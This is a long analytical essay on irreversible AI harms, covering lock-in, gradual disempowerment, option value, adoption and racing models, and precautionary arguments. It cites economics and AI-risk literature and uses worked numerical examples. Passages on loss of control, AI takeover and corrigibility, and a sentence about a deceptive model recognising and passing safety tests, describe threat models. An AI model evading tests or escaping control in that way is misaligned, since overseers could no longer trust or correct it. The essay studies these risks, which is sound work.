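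Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but he listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later supplied much of the missing detail, but lock-in on this scale has no precedent. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so it is hard to be confident about an institution lasting a million years.

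Lock-in can be irreversible for the people living under it without lasting a million years. An AI-enforced dictatorship that collapsed after 200 years would still have ruled several generations from birth to death. Claims about shorter periods need weaker assumptions and are much easier to believe.

### Slow dependence on AI

Jan Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a way people could lose influence without any AI system or dictator seizing it. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the conference version of their 2025 paper, starts from the fact that institutions serve people partly because they need people. For example, governments need taxpayers and companies need workers.

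Suppose a country raises 80% of its revenue from taxes connected with people's work. A general strike would soon leave the government short of money, so it has to listen to workers. Companies then replace most workers with AI, because rivals would undercut any company that didn't. Thirty years later, 80% of the revenue comes from taxes on the profits of AI companies, and a strike barely affects the budget. People have lost much of their ability to defend their rights, even though no law has taken those rights away.

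Other changes could make this loss harder to reverse. As Jedlička (2026) summarises the argument in *Why do we need social singularity?*, people lose their roles in economic decisions, AI-generated material changes the culture, and the state becomes an efficient bureaucracy in which citizens no longer take part. Kulveit and colleagues add that if states use AI to influence culture, people may find it harder to organise against these changes. They think the result would be permanent and could end in extinction, because human life needs land, energy and other resources that the AI economy could use for something else. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

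States that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison. Many are autocracies, which fits the argument, but Norway stayed democratic after it found oil. It already had strong democratic institutions, which suggests that countries should build protections for citizens before dependence sets in.

#### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička's main objection is that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. In real societies, he argues, people notice what is happening to them, interpret it and fight over it. Workers who expected to lose their bargaining power might strike while they still had it, and politicians could win votes by promising to protect them. The path could then branch or even reverse. His objection to a smooth, unresisted decline is persuasive, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička himself expects that conflict over AI could cause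 a serious social break before the disputed technology arrives.

A commenter in the forum thread *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* objects that gradual disempowerment is "exactly the sort of thing which corrigibility would solve". A corrigible AI system is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. If every system stayed correctable, a society that disliked its dependence on AI could in principle reverse it.

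Even if an AI would let people switch it off, somebody still has to give the order. A company's AI may obey its managers perfectly while they use it to replace their staff, and a manager who switches it off may lose business to a rival. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. Corrigible AI would keep reversal technically possible, but people would also need laws or agreements that allowed them to act together.

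The connection between slow dependence and an AI takeover is less clear. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one author conceded that the connection "isn't very fleshed-out" in the paper, but said they were interested in the process partly because it probably makes a takeover more likely. This may be the more convincing version of the argument, since a society that had handed its economy and administration to AI would find it harder to resist a system that turned against it.

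### Catastrophe without a decisive moment

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes. In a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. People often imagine irreversible disasters this way, and the philosopher Toby Ord has written that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock, perhaps a modest one, causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

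Kasirzadeh's main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated material has made public debate almost impossible, hackers have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids, and surveillance has destroyed trust in government. A healthy society could manage any one of these problems, but in this scenario they arrive together and each makes the others harder to fix.

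Harms that are each repairable can together become irreversible if they arrive faster than a society can repair them. Suppose a society needs nine months to recover from a certain kind of shock and can deal with only one at a time. If a shock comes once a year, the society recovers fully every time. If one comes every six months, then after five years it has had ten shocks, which need 90 months of work, and only 60 months to do it. It is 30 months behind, although it could have recovered from any one of the shocks alone. It could still catch up if the shocks stopped, unless the unrepaired damage has meanwhile destroyed the money, skills or trust that repairs require.

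Bales develops a similar model, in which harms interact and together do much more damage than they would separately. He claims only that the model is plausible enough to deserve attention, and he sets aside the ways AI might help, such as by improving cyber defence. This approach is reasonable for finding dangers, but it gives little evidence of how likely they are.

Jedlička objects that in Kasirzadeh's argument, as in that of Kulveit and colleagues, feedback always makes matters worse. This is slightly unfair, because Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries along the way and for citizens who resist surveillance. But in her account, their resistance leads governments to watch them more closely. That sometimes happens, but protest has also forced governments to give up powers, and she does not explain why it would stop doing so.

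The distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes is useful even if the accumulative scenario is unlikely. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses it to argue that an existing model of how humanity might survive AI would have to become more complicated to cover accumulative mechanisms. Safeguards against a decisive catastrophe, such as testing a powerful model before release, could all work while an accumulative one continued. Guarding against slow damage requires someone to track how well society is recovering between shocks.

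### How speed removes the chance to repair

People can correct a fault only if they notice it, decide what to do and fix it before the damage becomes irreversible. A fault that develops faster leaves less time for all three, even if it is no worse in other respects.

In August 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began making stock trades that nobody there had intended. The firm lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Staff then stopped the program, but most of the trades stood, and the firm survived only because investors rescued it. A human trader making the same mistake by telephone would have lost far less before a colleague noticed.

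The delay can also be political. Suppose officials illegally take control of a country's AI-run police, and the courts need six months to rule against them. If the officials need two years to replace everyone who could enforce the ruling, the courts can still stop them. If AI lets them do it in two months, the ruling comes four months too late to reverse the takeover.

Speed can also help with repairs, since AI can watch for faults and respond faster than a person. Bales's model assumes that change stays slow enough for people to engage with it, at least with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions, rather than becoming radical over weeks, days or even hours. At that faster pace, defenders would have to let AI make many corrections without human approval, and they would need to trust it before the emergency began. The EU code lists "high velocity" separately from difficulty of reversal,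 but in practice harm that spreads quickly is often harder to reverse.

#### The whale and the sea cow

Hunting has caused both reversible and irreversible harm. About 27,000 humpback whales lived in the western South Atlantic in the early nineteenth century, but by the 1950s whalers had left fewer than 500. Governments agreed to protect humpbacks in the 1960s, and by 2019 the population was back to about 25,000. The whales that had been killed could not be brought back, but the population recovered in about two human generations, and people had to do little except stop hunting.

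Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, lived around a few islands in the North Pacific. European sailors first came across it in 1741, and it was extinct by 1768. Hunters killed it for food on long voyages, probably without knowing how few there were. Nobody was counting the animals, no authority could have stopped the hunters in time, and a ban today could not bring the species back.

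The humpbacks recovered because enough survived to breed, the decline was slow enough for people to notice, and the harm stopped when the hunting did. AI harms vary on all three points. Copied weights remain available after the developer stops distributing them, whereas a country that had become dependent on AI might still have time to change course. Protecting the humpbacks also required governments that could make whalers obey. After a loss of control or a lock-in, there might be no such authority left.

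### How secure are the claims?

The harms below are ranked by how confident anyone can be that they would last once they had happened, not by their likelihood or size. Copying ranks high even though most copied models do little damage. Lock-in could affect everyone, but it ranks low because it is harder to be confident that it would last.

| Rank | Mechanism | What people could not restore | Strongest reason for doubt | Security of the claim |
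|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Death and extinction | The dead and, after extinction, anyone who could rebuild | Some people would probably survive most disasters | Certain once it has happened |
| 2 | Copying | Control over a model or knowledge that has spread widely | Better defences may make old copies less dangerous | Very strong for the copies, weaker for the harm they do |
| 3 | Self-sustaining processes | The lives lost before the process ends | People have ended epidemics and eradicated smallpox | Strong for the deaths, weak for the process |
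| 4 | Loss of control | The ability to correct or stop the system | The system may still depend on people for power and chips | Strong if the loss is complete, but nobody has observed such a case |
| 5 | Lock-in | Later generations' freedom to change the order | It needs reliably obedient AI and no serious rival | Plausible for generations, speculative for millions of years |
| 6 | Slow dependence | People's influence over the institutions that govern them | People may notice and resist while they still have influence | Weakest, because there are many chances to change course |

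## Whether irreversibility justifies acting under uncertainty

If nobody can undo a harm, it seems right to wait before risking it. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when that is true, at first with forests and rivers in mind. Arrow and Fisher (1974) laid the foundations in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

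A typical case is a forest that its owner could clear for farming. The owner knows roughly what the crops would earn but not what the forest is worth, since its plants might contain a valuable medicine. An owner who clears the forest cannot bring it back if somebody later discovers the medicine, but one who preserves it can still clear it next year. A simple cost-benefit analysis compares clearing the forest now with preserving it forever, and leaves out the option of preserving it now and deciding later.

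That third choice can be worth more than either of the others, and economists call the difference option value or, in environmental economics, "quasi-option value". The OECD's *Quasi-option value* lists three conditions for it: the outcome must be uncertain, the decision must be irreversible, and waiting must bring new information. The owner gains nothing by waiting if they will know no more next year than they do now.

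### A two-period example

The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deploying a system brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous, in which case deploying it causes permanent harm of 150.

Deploying now earns 20 over the two periods and has an expected loss of 15 (10% × 150), so its net expected value is 5. A developer who looks only at this result would deploy now.

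Now suppose the developer can wait one period and find out for certain whether the system is dangerous. The developer gives up the first period's 10, then deploys only if the system is safe. Waiting is therefore worth 90% × 10, or 9, which is 4 more than deploying now.

| What the developer can do | Deploy now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the truth by waiting, but not undo the harm | 5 | 9 |
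| Neither learn by waiting nor undo the harm | 5 | 0 |
| Learn the truth by waiting, or stop the harm after one period at a loss of 20 | 17 | 9 |

In the second row, the developer learns nothing by waiting. Deploying for the one remaining period would earn 10 with an expected loss of 15, so the developer would not deploy, and waiting would be worth nothing. In the third row, a developer who deploys now earns 10 in the first period and has a 90% chance of earning another 10 in the second. The 10% chance of losing 20 is an expected loss of 2, so the expected total is 10 + 9 − 2 = 17. Waiting is better only in the first row, where the harm is permanent and the developer can learn about it in advance.

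The chance to learn by waiting also lowers the risk a developer should accept. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous. If the developer would learn nothing by waiting, it should deploy when 20 − 150p is more than 0, which means p is below about 13%. If waiting would reveal whether the system is dangerous, it should deploy now only when 20 − 150p is more than 10 × (1 − p), the value of waiting, which means p is below about 7%. A developer who puts p at 10% should therefore deploy if there is nothing to learn and wait if there is.

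At 5%, deploying now is worth 12.5 and waiting is worth 9.5, so the developer should deploy even though the harm would be permanent. Arrow and Fisher accepted such results. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes them as saying that irreversibility alone doesn't rule out an action. It is one drawback to weigh against the benefits.

Real tests are imperfect, which lowers the value of waiting. If a test misses a dangerous system, the developer deploys it in the second period, earns 10 and causes harm of 150, for a net loss of 140. With a 10% chance of danger, a test that misses half of all dangerous systems reduces the value of waiting by 7, from 9 to 2, and deploying now becomes better. Waiting is better only if the test catches more than about 71% of dangerous systems, assuming it never raises a false alarm. A test that a deceptive model could recognise and pass might catch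 far fewer.

### Where the result does not hold

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) shows that the prospect of better information does not always discourage irreversible decisions. It does discourage an all-or-nothing decision that nobody can reverse, and it discourages a planner from turning farmland into highways. But its effect on how much a person saves is ambiguous. Money spent today is gone, so spending is irreversible in the same sense as paving a field. Yet someone who will learn next month whether their job is safe might save less in the meantime, because early news would give them time to adjust. Epstein found a similar ambiguity in a model of a firm.

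A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise. The effect still fails if people are unwilling to move consumption from one period to another. The argument is therefore more reliable for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to publish a model's weights, than for matters of degree, such as how much computing power a country should build.

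Precaution can also be irreversible. A power company that installs equipment to cut its emissions cannot get the money back if climate change turns out to be mild. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, explains that the chance of learning more is a reason to emit less today, in case the damage is permanent, but also a reason to invest less in pollution control, in case the investment is wasted. Which reason is stronger depends on the numbers. Saphores and Carr find no simple effect in either direction when uncertainty about the environment is small, but conclude that governments should curb emissions immediately when that uncertainty is large enough.

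AI policy has the same two sides. If a government halts AI development for two years, research teams may break up and investors may lose money they have already put into data centres. Delay also means losing the lives that Bostrom includes in his models. Going too fast, on the other hand, might lead to copied weights, lost control and locked-in power.

Regulation itself can be hard to reverse. The worked example assumes that the developer is free to deploy in the second period if the system proves safe. If a temporary ban has a 20% chance of becoming permanent, waiting is worth 80% of 9, or 7.2, which is still more than the 5 from deploying now. If the chance is above about 44%, waiting is worth less than 5, and deploying now is better. A government can reduce the problem with a law that expires unless legislators renew it, but the law could expire while the danger is growing.

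Option value is a reason to choose whichever decision is easier to change later. People who disagree about AI often disagree about which decision that is, so the same argument can support opposing political positions.

### A model in which time brings knowledge

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, according to Business and Finance. He then wrote *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) with his colleague Todd Lensman, which models how quickly an economy should adopt a technology such as AI. In the model, each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have switched would then be unable to switch back. Their example is a country that puts chatbots in its secondary schools, finds that they harm learning and cannot get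 rid of them.

A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain this year is more than

μ × λ × η × the loss from being trapped.

Here μ is the probability that the technology will lead to a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if there is going to be one, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The loss includes the output the sector would have had with the old technology and the damage it continues to suffer. Acemoglu and Lensman start with μ = 20%, λ = 5% and η = 50%, which multiply to 0.5%. A sector should therefore wait until its gain this year is more than 0.5% of the loss.

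Each year without a disaster makes a later disaster less likely, so μ falls. By their formula, it drops from 20% to about 8% after 20 uneventful years and about 3% after 40. Society should begin with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and add others as it becomes more confident. In their example, where damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

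Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, because they assume that damage grows along with the technology's abilities. At their discount rate of 4% a year, permanent damage that starts at 1 unit a year and grows by 2.6% annually has a present value of about 71. If it grows by 3.8% annually, its present value is 500. The benefits of a safe technology grow in the same way, but a short delay hardly reduces them because most of them come far in the future.

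These dates depend heavily on the assumptions. The 3.8% case is so slow partly because the growth rate is almost as high as the discount rate. The model also assumes that the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one, so waiting loses no output at first. With growth of 2.6%, no sector switches for about 18 years under the formula. A company that already saves money with AI would lose those savings by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution in interpreting their conclusions and say there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values that matter.

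Acemoglu and Lensman's argument about who should decide when to adopt AI is stronger. A company that adopts AI bears only part of any damage, so it will usually adopt too early. Sectors can also adopt in the wrong order. AI that spreads false stories might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, which would then be among the first to use it. A tax on AI could slow adoption in every sector, but it could change the order only if the rate differed between sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also suggest letting low-risk sectors adopt freely while the most dangerous ones wait until a set date.

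### A model in which only use brings knowledge

In that model, society learns at the same speed whether it uses AI or not. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changed this assumption and got a different answer. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) compares "lab learning", which needs no adoption, with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only by using AI. The more widely they use it, the more likely they are to notice harm.

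Suppose, again with invented numbers, that using AI throughout the economy brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, and that harmful AI would also cause damage of 50 in each. If society could not learn whether AI is harmful, it should adopt AI when the probability of harm is below 20%. If using AI in the first period reveals any harm and society can then withdraw it, the calculation changes. With a probability of harm p, the first period is worth 10 − 50p and the second is worth 10 × (1 − p), since society keeps using AI only if it is harmless. The total is positive as long as p is below 33%. The chance to learn therefore raises the acceptable probability of harm from 20% to 33%, whereas it lowered it from 13% to 7% in the earlier example, because here the information comes only from acting.

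If society cannot withdraw AI but can learn about its harms by using it, the best choice is often partial adoption. With the same numbers and a 15% probability of harm, learning lowers the best first-period adoption rate in Gans's model from 100% to about 71%. At a 21% probability, it raises the best rate from zero to about 47%.

| | People can withdraw AI | People cannot withdraw AI |
|---|---|---|
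| They learn by using it | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists may adopt faster |
| They learn in the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists do not change |

Fisher and Hanemann had drawn the same distinction in 1985, for natural resources. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the sea, so getting the information requires some development. But a biologist can find out whether a forest's plants have medical uses by studying them where they grow, without cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann thought the second kind of case was often more relevant, but said that this was a question for evidence.

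For AI, the answer depends on whether the harm can be assessed before release. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Laboratory tests cannot establish how millions of teenagers will do their homework once they all have the same chatbot. By contrast, experts can test whether a model explains how to make a pathogen without giving the model to anyone who would want to make one. Gans says that laboratory learning works well for drugs and building materials, and less well where the result depends on how people respond.

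Gans's model is therefore better for gradual harms to schools, jobs and public debate, provided people can still withdraw the technology. For harms that could be very large the first time they occur, Acemoglu and Lensman's is better, because learning by doing cannot prevent a catastrophe that is itself the first evidence of the danger.

Both models also simplify what people learn by treating AI as a single technology that is either harmful or not, so that every year without disaster is evidence of safety. But developers replace their AI systems several times a year, and a year without disaster is little evidence that a more capable successor will be safe. The laboratory is not always safe either, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

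#### Learning from a small trial

Fisher and Hanemann point out that even if learning requires use, that justifies only a small start when a small amount of development provides most of the information. For example, a hospital group could try a diagnostic system in two of its 40 hospitals and would probably learn most of what it needed to know.

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, applies this idea to companies. A company can deploy an AI system now, wait, or pay for a limited trial that teaches it how to use the technology. The trial is better than waiting when its lessons are worth more than it costs. Rapid progress can make a company more willing to experiment but less willing to commit, because a system built into its operations today may soon be out of date. Tewari's model leaves out competition between companies, and Tewari works at a venture capital firm.

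A trial has to be limited in its consequences as well as its size. Two hospitals testing a diagnostic system can stop using it, but a developer who sends a model's weights to 100 outside researchers loses control of them if one researcher publishes the file.

Gans adds two ways to keep choices open while people learn. One is to invest in limiting damage, for example through better cybersecurity, so that harms discovered by experience are less severe. The other is to fund several different designs for AI, so that an alternative exists if the dominant one proves harmful. He cites the precedent of nuclear power, where early decisions that served military needs steered later reactors away from designs that might have been safer or more efficient.

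### When a rival will not wait

All of these calculations assume that the person who waits controls whether the danger arises. In a race, that is no longer true.

Suppose the developer in the first example is certain that a rival will deploy a similar system now. If the system is dangerous, both companies suffer the harm. If the developer also deploys, it earns 20 and faces an expected loss of 15, for a total of 5. If it waits, it faces the same expected loss but earns nothing, because the rival takes the market, so its total is −15 and deploying is better by 20.

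Making the catastrophe ten times worse does not change this. The expected loss rises to 150 for both choices, so deploying is worth −130 and waiting −150, still a difference of 20. Because the loss is the same for both choices, its size does not affect the decision. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the "cancellation effect" and uses "suicide region" for the conditions under which rational developers deploy even though they expect a negative result. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because the expected result falls while the incentive to go first stays the same.

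The losses cancel only if a second deployment adds no danger. Suppose each system has an independent 10% chance of causing the catastrophe. If both companies deploy, the chance of catastrophe is 19%, compared with 10% if the developer waits. If the catastrophe is a loss of 150, deploying is worth 20 − 28.5, or −8.5, which is still better than −15 for waiting. If the loss is 1,500, deploying is worth −265 and waiting −150, so a selfish developer should wait even though the rival has not. Fear of the outcome can therefore restrain a company that believes its own system adds to the risk, but a company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may believe that its system reduces the risk.

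The result also depends on how the rival would respond. If each company would wait as long as the other did, both could get the 9 from waiting in the first example instead of the 5 from deploying. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the model describes the situation before a race begins, and that once a race is under way, each side expects the other to accelerate. The disagreement is partly about trust, because a company that could verify its rival had stopped would be closer to the situation Abraham, Kavner and Moon describe.

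Tan proposes changing the payoffs. Governments could make developers liable for the harm, but no court could collect damages after an existential catastrophe, so the threat of liability would have to deter developers beforehand. The winner could also be required to share its profits. In the example, if a company that deployed alone had to give half of its 20 to the one that waited, the waiting company would get 10. That is more than it would earn by deploying too, if the two companies split the market evenly and each had costs.

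Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't stop the race, because the prize for winning remains. Amodei's response to the attack on Hugging Face partly supports this, since he called for a joint slowdown but did not offer to slow down alone.

Tan's assumption that the second company gets almost nothing is extreme. Several AI companies now sell competing models, and the one in second place still earns money. If a company loses little by being late, waiting keeps much of its value. A developer with a lead can also wait until its rivals catch up. For a developer without a lead, the argument from irreversibility supports working for an agreement or a law far more than it supports stopping on its own.

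### Extreme stakes

In the examples so far, people can compare the losses with the benefits. Some people argue for precaution on the grounds that this comparison no longer works when the loss could be the end of civilisation. Their arguments don't depend on option value, because they could justify giving up a technology even if nobody would learn anything by waiting.

#### Fat tails

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the worst outcomes can dominate a cost-benefit analysis even when they are very unlikely. Whether they do depends on how quickly the probability falls as the loss grows.

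Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing 10, and that each loss ten times larger is a thousand times less likely. The first loss adds 1 to the expected total, the next adds 0.01 and the one after that 0.0001, so an analyst can safely ignore the extremes. Now suppose that each loss ten times larger is only ten times less likely, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. A loss of 100 has a chance of 1 in 100, a loss of 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 1,000, and each adds another 1, so the total keeps growing as the analyst includes larger losses.

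Weitzman argued that limited data cannot rule out extreme outcomes, so the probability distribution has fat tails. He also assumed that each further loss hurts more as people approach having nothing. Under certain conditions, these two premises imply that society should pay almost any amount to avoid the risk, a result he called the "dismal theorem". In practice, the amount depends on where the analyst caps the loss, for example at the value of civilisation, which nobody knows.

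The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters but thought the theorem held only under narrow conditions. One is that people would pay an unlimited amount to remove even a tiny chance of losing everything. Nobody behaves that way towards asteroids, which could also destroy civilisation. He also argued that a climate catastrophe would happen only if governments did nothing as the evidence got worse, when they could change course.

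Nordhaus's first objection applies to AI as much as to climate. Extinction would be a finite loss to the 8 billion people alive, so it can't justify unlimited spending on their behalf. His point about changing course is weaker for AI, because the climate warms over decades, whereas people might have little time to respond to an AI system that escaped their control. Weitzman's more modest lesson still applies. An analysis of AI that considers only the most likely outcome may leave out most of the expected harm.

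#### Precautionary principles

Precautionary principles are rules for acting against a possible harm before it is proven. The strongest versions give the worst case priority over everything else. In 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a "heuristics of fear", which Li (2026) summarises in *Metis AI* as giving disproportionate weight to catastrophic outcomes when consequences are irreversible.

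Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, including inaction, because every option carries risk. If a country bans an AI system that might help someone make a pathogen, it may also lose a vaccine that the system would have helped to design. Officials following the principle would have to avoid both dangers, which is impossible.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein defends two narrower principles. When a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. This principle turns Arrow and Fisher's argument into a rule for officials, and it implies that the option has a limited value. When a harm could be catastrophic, regulators should take special precautions against the worst case. His reasons do not assume infinite losses. People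 tend to underestimate the expected harm from very large disasters, and politicians put off precautions because the costs come now and the benefits come much later. It is also sometimes impossible to assign a probability to the harm.

For that last situation, some people recommend maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin works well when a precaution imposes little burden and has no terrible outcome of its own, as with screening orders for synthetic DNA. It is much less helpful for deciding whether to ban advanced AI permanently, because the worst outcome without AI might be an epidemic or a nuclear war that AI could have helped to prevent. If both worst cases are extinction, maximin gives no reason to prefer either option, and officials again have to ask how likely each outcome is.

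#### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough loss can outweigh any improbability, someone can always win an argument by describing a bigger loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom later presented it as a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward.

Suppose a stranger asks for $10 and promises to save a trillion trillion lives by magic. A sensible person might put the chance that the stranger will do it at one in a billion billion. The expected number of lives saved is still a million, far more than $10 could save otherwise. Almost everyone thinks the person should keep the money. Critics of existential risk arguments say that governments should likewise refuse to reorganise society around a tiny chance of an unimaginable loss.

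The Pascalian objection works against some arguments about AI but not others. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10%. That estimate may be badly wrong, but it is far higher than one in a billion billion. Calling the argument Pascalian doesn't show that the estimate is too high, so someone who rejects it should explain why the risk is lower.

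A decision should depend, however, on how much the proposed action changes the risk. A government programme that lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save an expected 8 million of the people now alive. A single letter to a legislator that lowered the chance by one in a trillion would save an expected 0.008 of them. The letter looks valuable only if its writer also counts, say, ten million billion people who might live in the future, which raises the expected number of lives saved to 10,000. Arguments like the one for the letter do resemble Pascal's mugging.

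Ignoring every probability below some cut-off would stop the mugger, but it would also allow small risks to add up to a large one. If officials ignored all risks below one in a million, they could approve 100,000 separate projects that each had a one-in-two-million chance of causing a catastrophe, making the combined chance about 5%. A better response is to be suspicious of any argument that works only because of the size of the number at the end.

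#### Thorstad's criticisms

The philosopher David Thorstad examines where those large numbers come from in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), and argues that a high risk of extinction can lower the value of reducing that risk now.

His simplest model gives every century the same value v and the same chance r of extinction. If humanity survives this century, the value of this century and all later ones together is v/r. Suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, so that it falls by f × r. The gain is

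f × r × v/r = f × v.

The risk r cancels out, so even removing all of this century's danger (f = 1) would gain only v, the value of one century. If the risk is 20% a century, those who survive this one face the same danger in the next, and humanity is likely to die out before long anyway. One extra century is still worth a great deal, since about 13 billion people are born in a century at today's rate, but that is far fewer than the trillions of lives some advocates mention.

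The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect to last about 1,000 more, so removing the 20% risk adds about 200 centuries on average. Thorstad calls the belief that the danger is temporary the "time of perils" hypothesis and thinks its supporters have not given enough evidence for it.

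Many people who worry about AI would reply that AI is also the reason to expect a long, safe future. A well-controlled superintelligence might protect humanity from other dangers, or a stable political order might prevent anyone from building dangerous systems. This reply is coherent, but it makes the enormous value of the future depend on another speculative claim about what AI will do. It is also hard to reconcile with warnings about lock-in, since an order stable enough to end all danger might also be impossible to change.

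In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), Thorstad identifies further problems. Some calculations assume an action will lower the risk in every future century, when people today can mostly affect the risk in their own. Others leave out the risks the action would not address, or assume the population will be as large as the planet or galaxy can support, although birth rates are falling. He finds that correcting these errors can reduce the estimated value of lowering existential risk by many orders of magnitude.

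Thorstad's criticisms apply to the value of future generations. They don't affect Jones's case for spending heavily on safety, which holds even when counting only the 8 billion people now alive. But they do weaken the claim that almost any sacrifice today is worthwhile because the future is so large.

### Applying the argument to particular decisions

Irreversibility is a good reason for precaution when the harm would be permanent, waiting or testing would reveal something useful, the person who waits can prevent the harm, and it is easier to end the precaution than to undo the harm. Few decisions about AI meet all four conditions equally well.

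| Decision | What favours precaution | What weakens the case | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay publishing the weights of a model with possible biological dangers | Nobody can recall the copies, and experts can test the model first | An equally capable model may already be public | Strong |
| Prepare safeguards before the danger is certain | They keep later choices open, and many are useful anyway | Some will be wasted or out of date | Strong for cheap safeguards |
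| Keep AI tutors out of schools until more is known | Schools may come to depend on them | Much of the evidence comes only from use | Weak for a ban, stronger for small trials |
| Stop one company's development | The company avoids adding to the danger itself | Rivals may continue, and the company loses its influence | Weak without a lead or an agreement |
| Halt advanced AI worldwide | It could prevent a loss of control that nobody could reverse | It costs lives and growth, and may be hard to end | Depends on what people learn during the halt |

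The worldwide halt is the hardest case, because both acting and waiting could do permanent harm. In the first example, a developer who learns nothing by waiting should deploy at a 10% risk, because they would face the same choice a period later with less time to enjoy the benefits. A halt without a research programme would put governments in that position. Timing matters too, for the reason Amodei gave against a pause in 2023. Governments might learn little from a halt that came too early, and one that came too late might not prevent the harm. If the risk is high enough, a halt would be justified even if nothing was learned from it. In the example, this happens a little above 13%, when deploying is worse than never using the system.

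## What can be known about systems not yet built

In the worked examples, the developer should deploy if the chance of danger is 5% and wait if it is 10%, but those probabilities were invented. Nobody can calculate the real one from past cases, because there have been no AI catastrophes. People who need a figure rely on expert judgement, experiments on existing models, past accidents and the record of earlier warnings.

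### Asking experts for a number

The 272 experts who chose their top concerns for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also estimated the probability of different levels of harm. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise their own, over three rounds between September and November 2025. For 18 of the 24 risks, their average estimate was at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies added no new safeguards.

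Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, ranked highest at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), followed by AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. Both figures fell to about 12% when the experts assumed practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The survey did not define those efforts, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

"Catastrophic" outcomes included more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, and damage to something like democracy on the scale of a civilisation. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, so a country could recover from some outcomes that count as catastrophic. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after finding that some of the risks already cause larger losses every year.

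A heading on MIT's summary page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states as fact that 18 of the risks have a probability of 10% or more, but the paper describes the figures as summaries of what experts believe, "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and warns readers not to combine them. The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how far the risks overlap, which the experts did not estimate. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, that combined chance would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if a single event would bring about all 18.

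The sample may also overrepresent worried experts. Some experts nominated themselves, and 163 of the 826 people invited through the two channels the researchers could track completed the survey. Between 34 and 163 specialists rated each risk, and people who specialise in a danger may be unusually concerned about it.

### Experts against superforecasters

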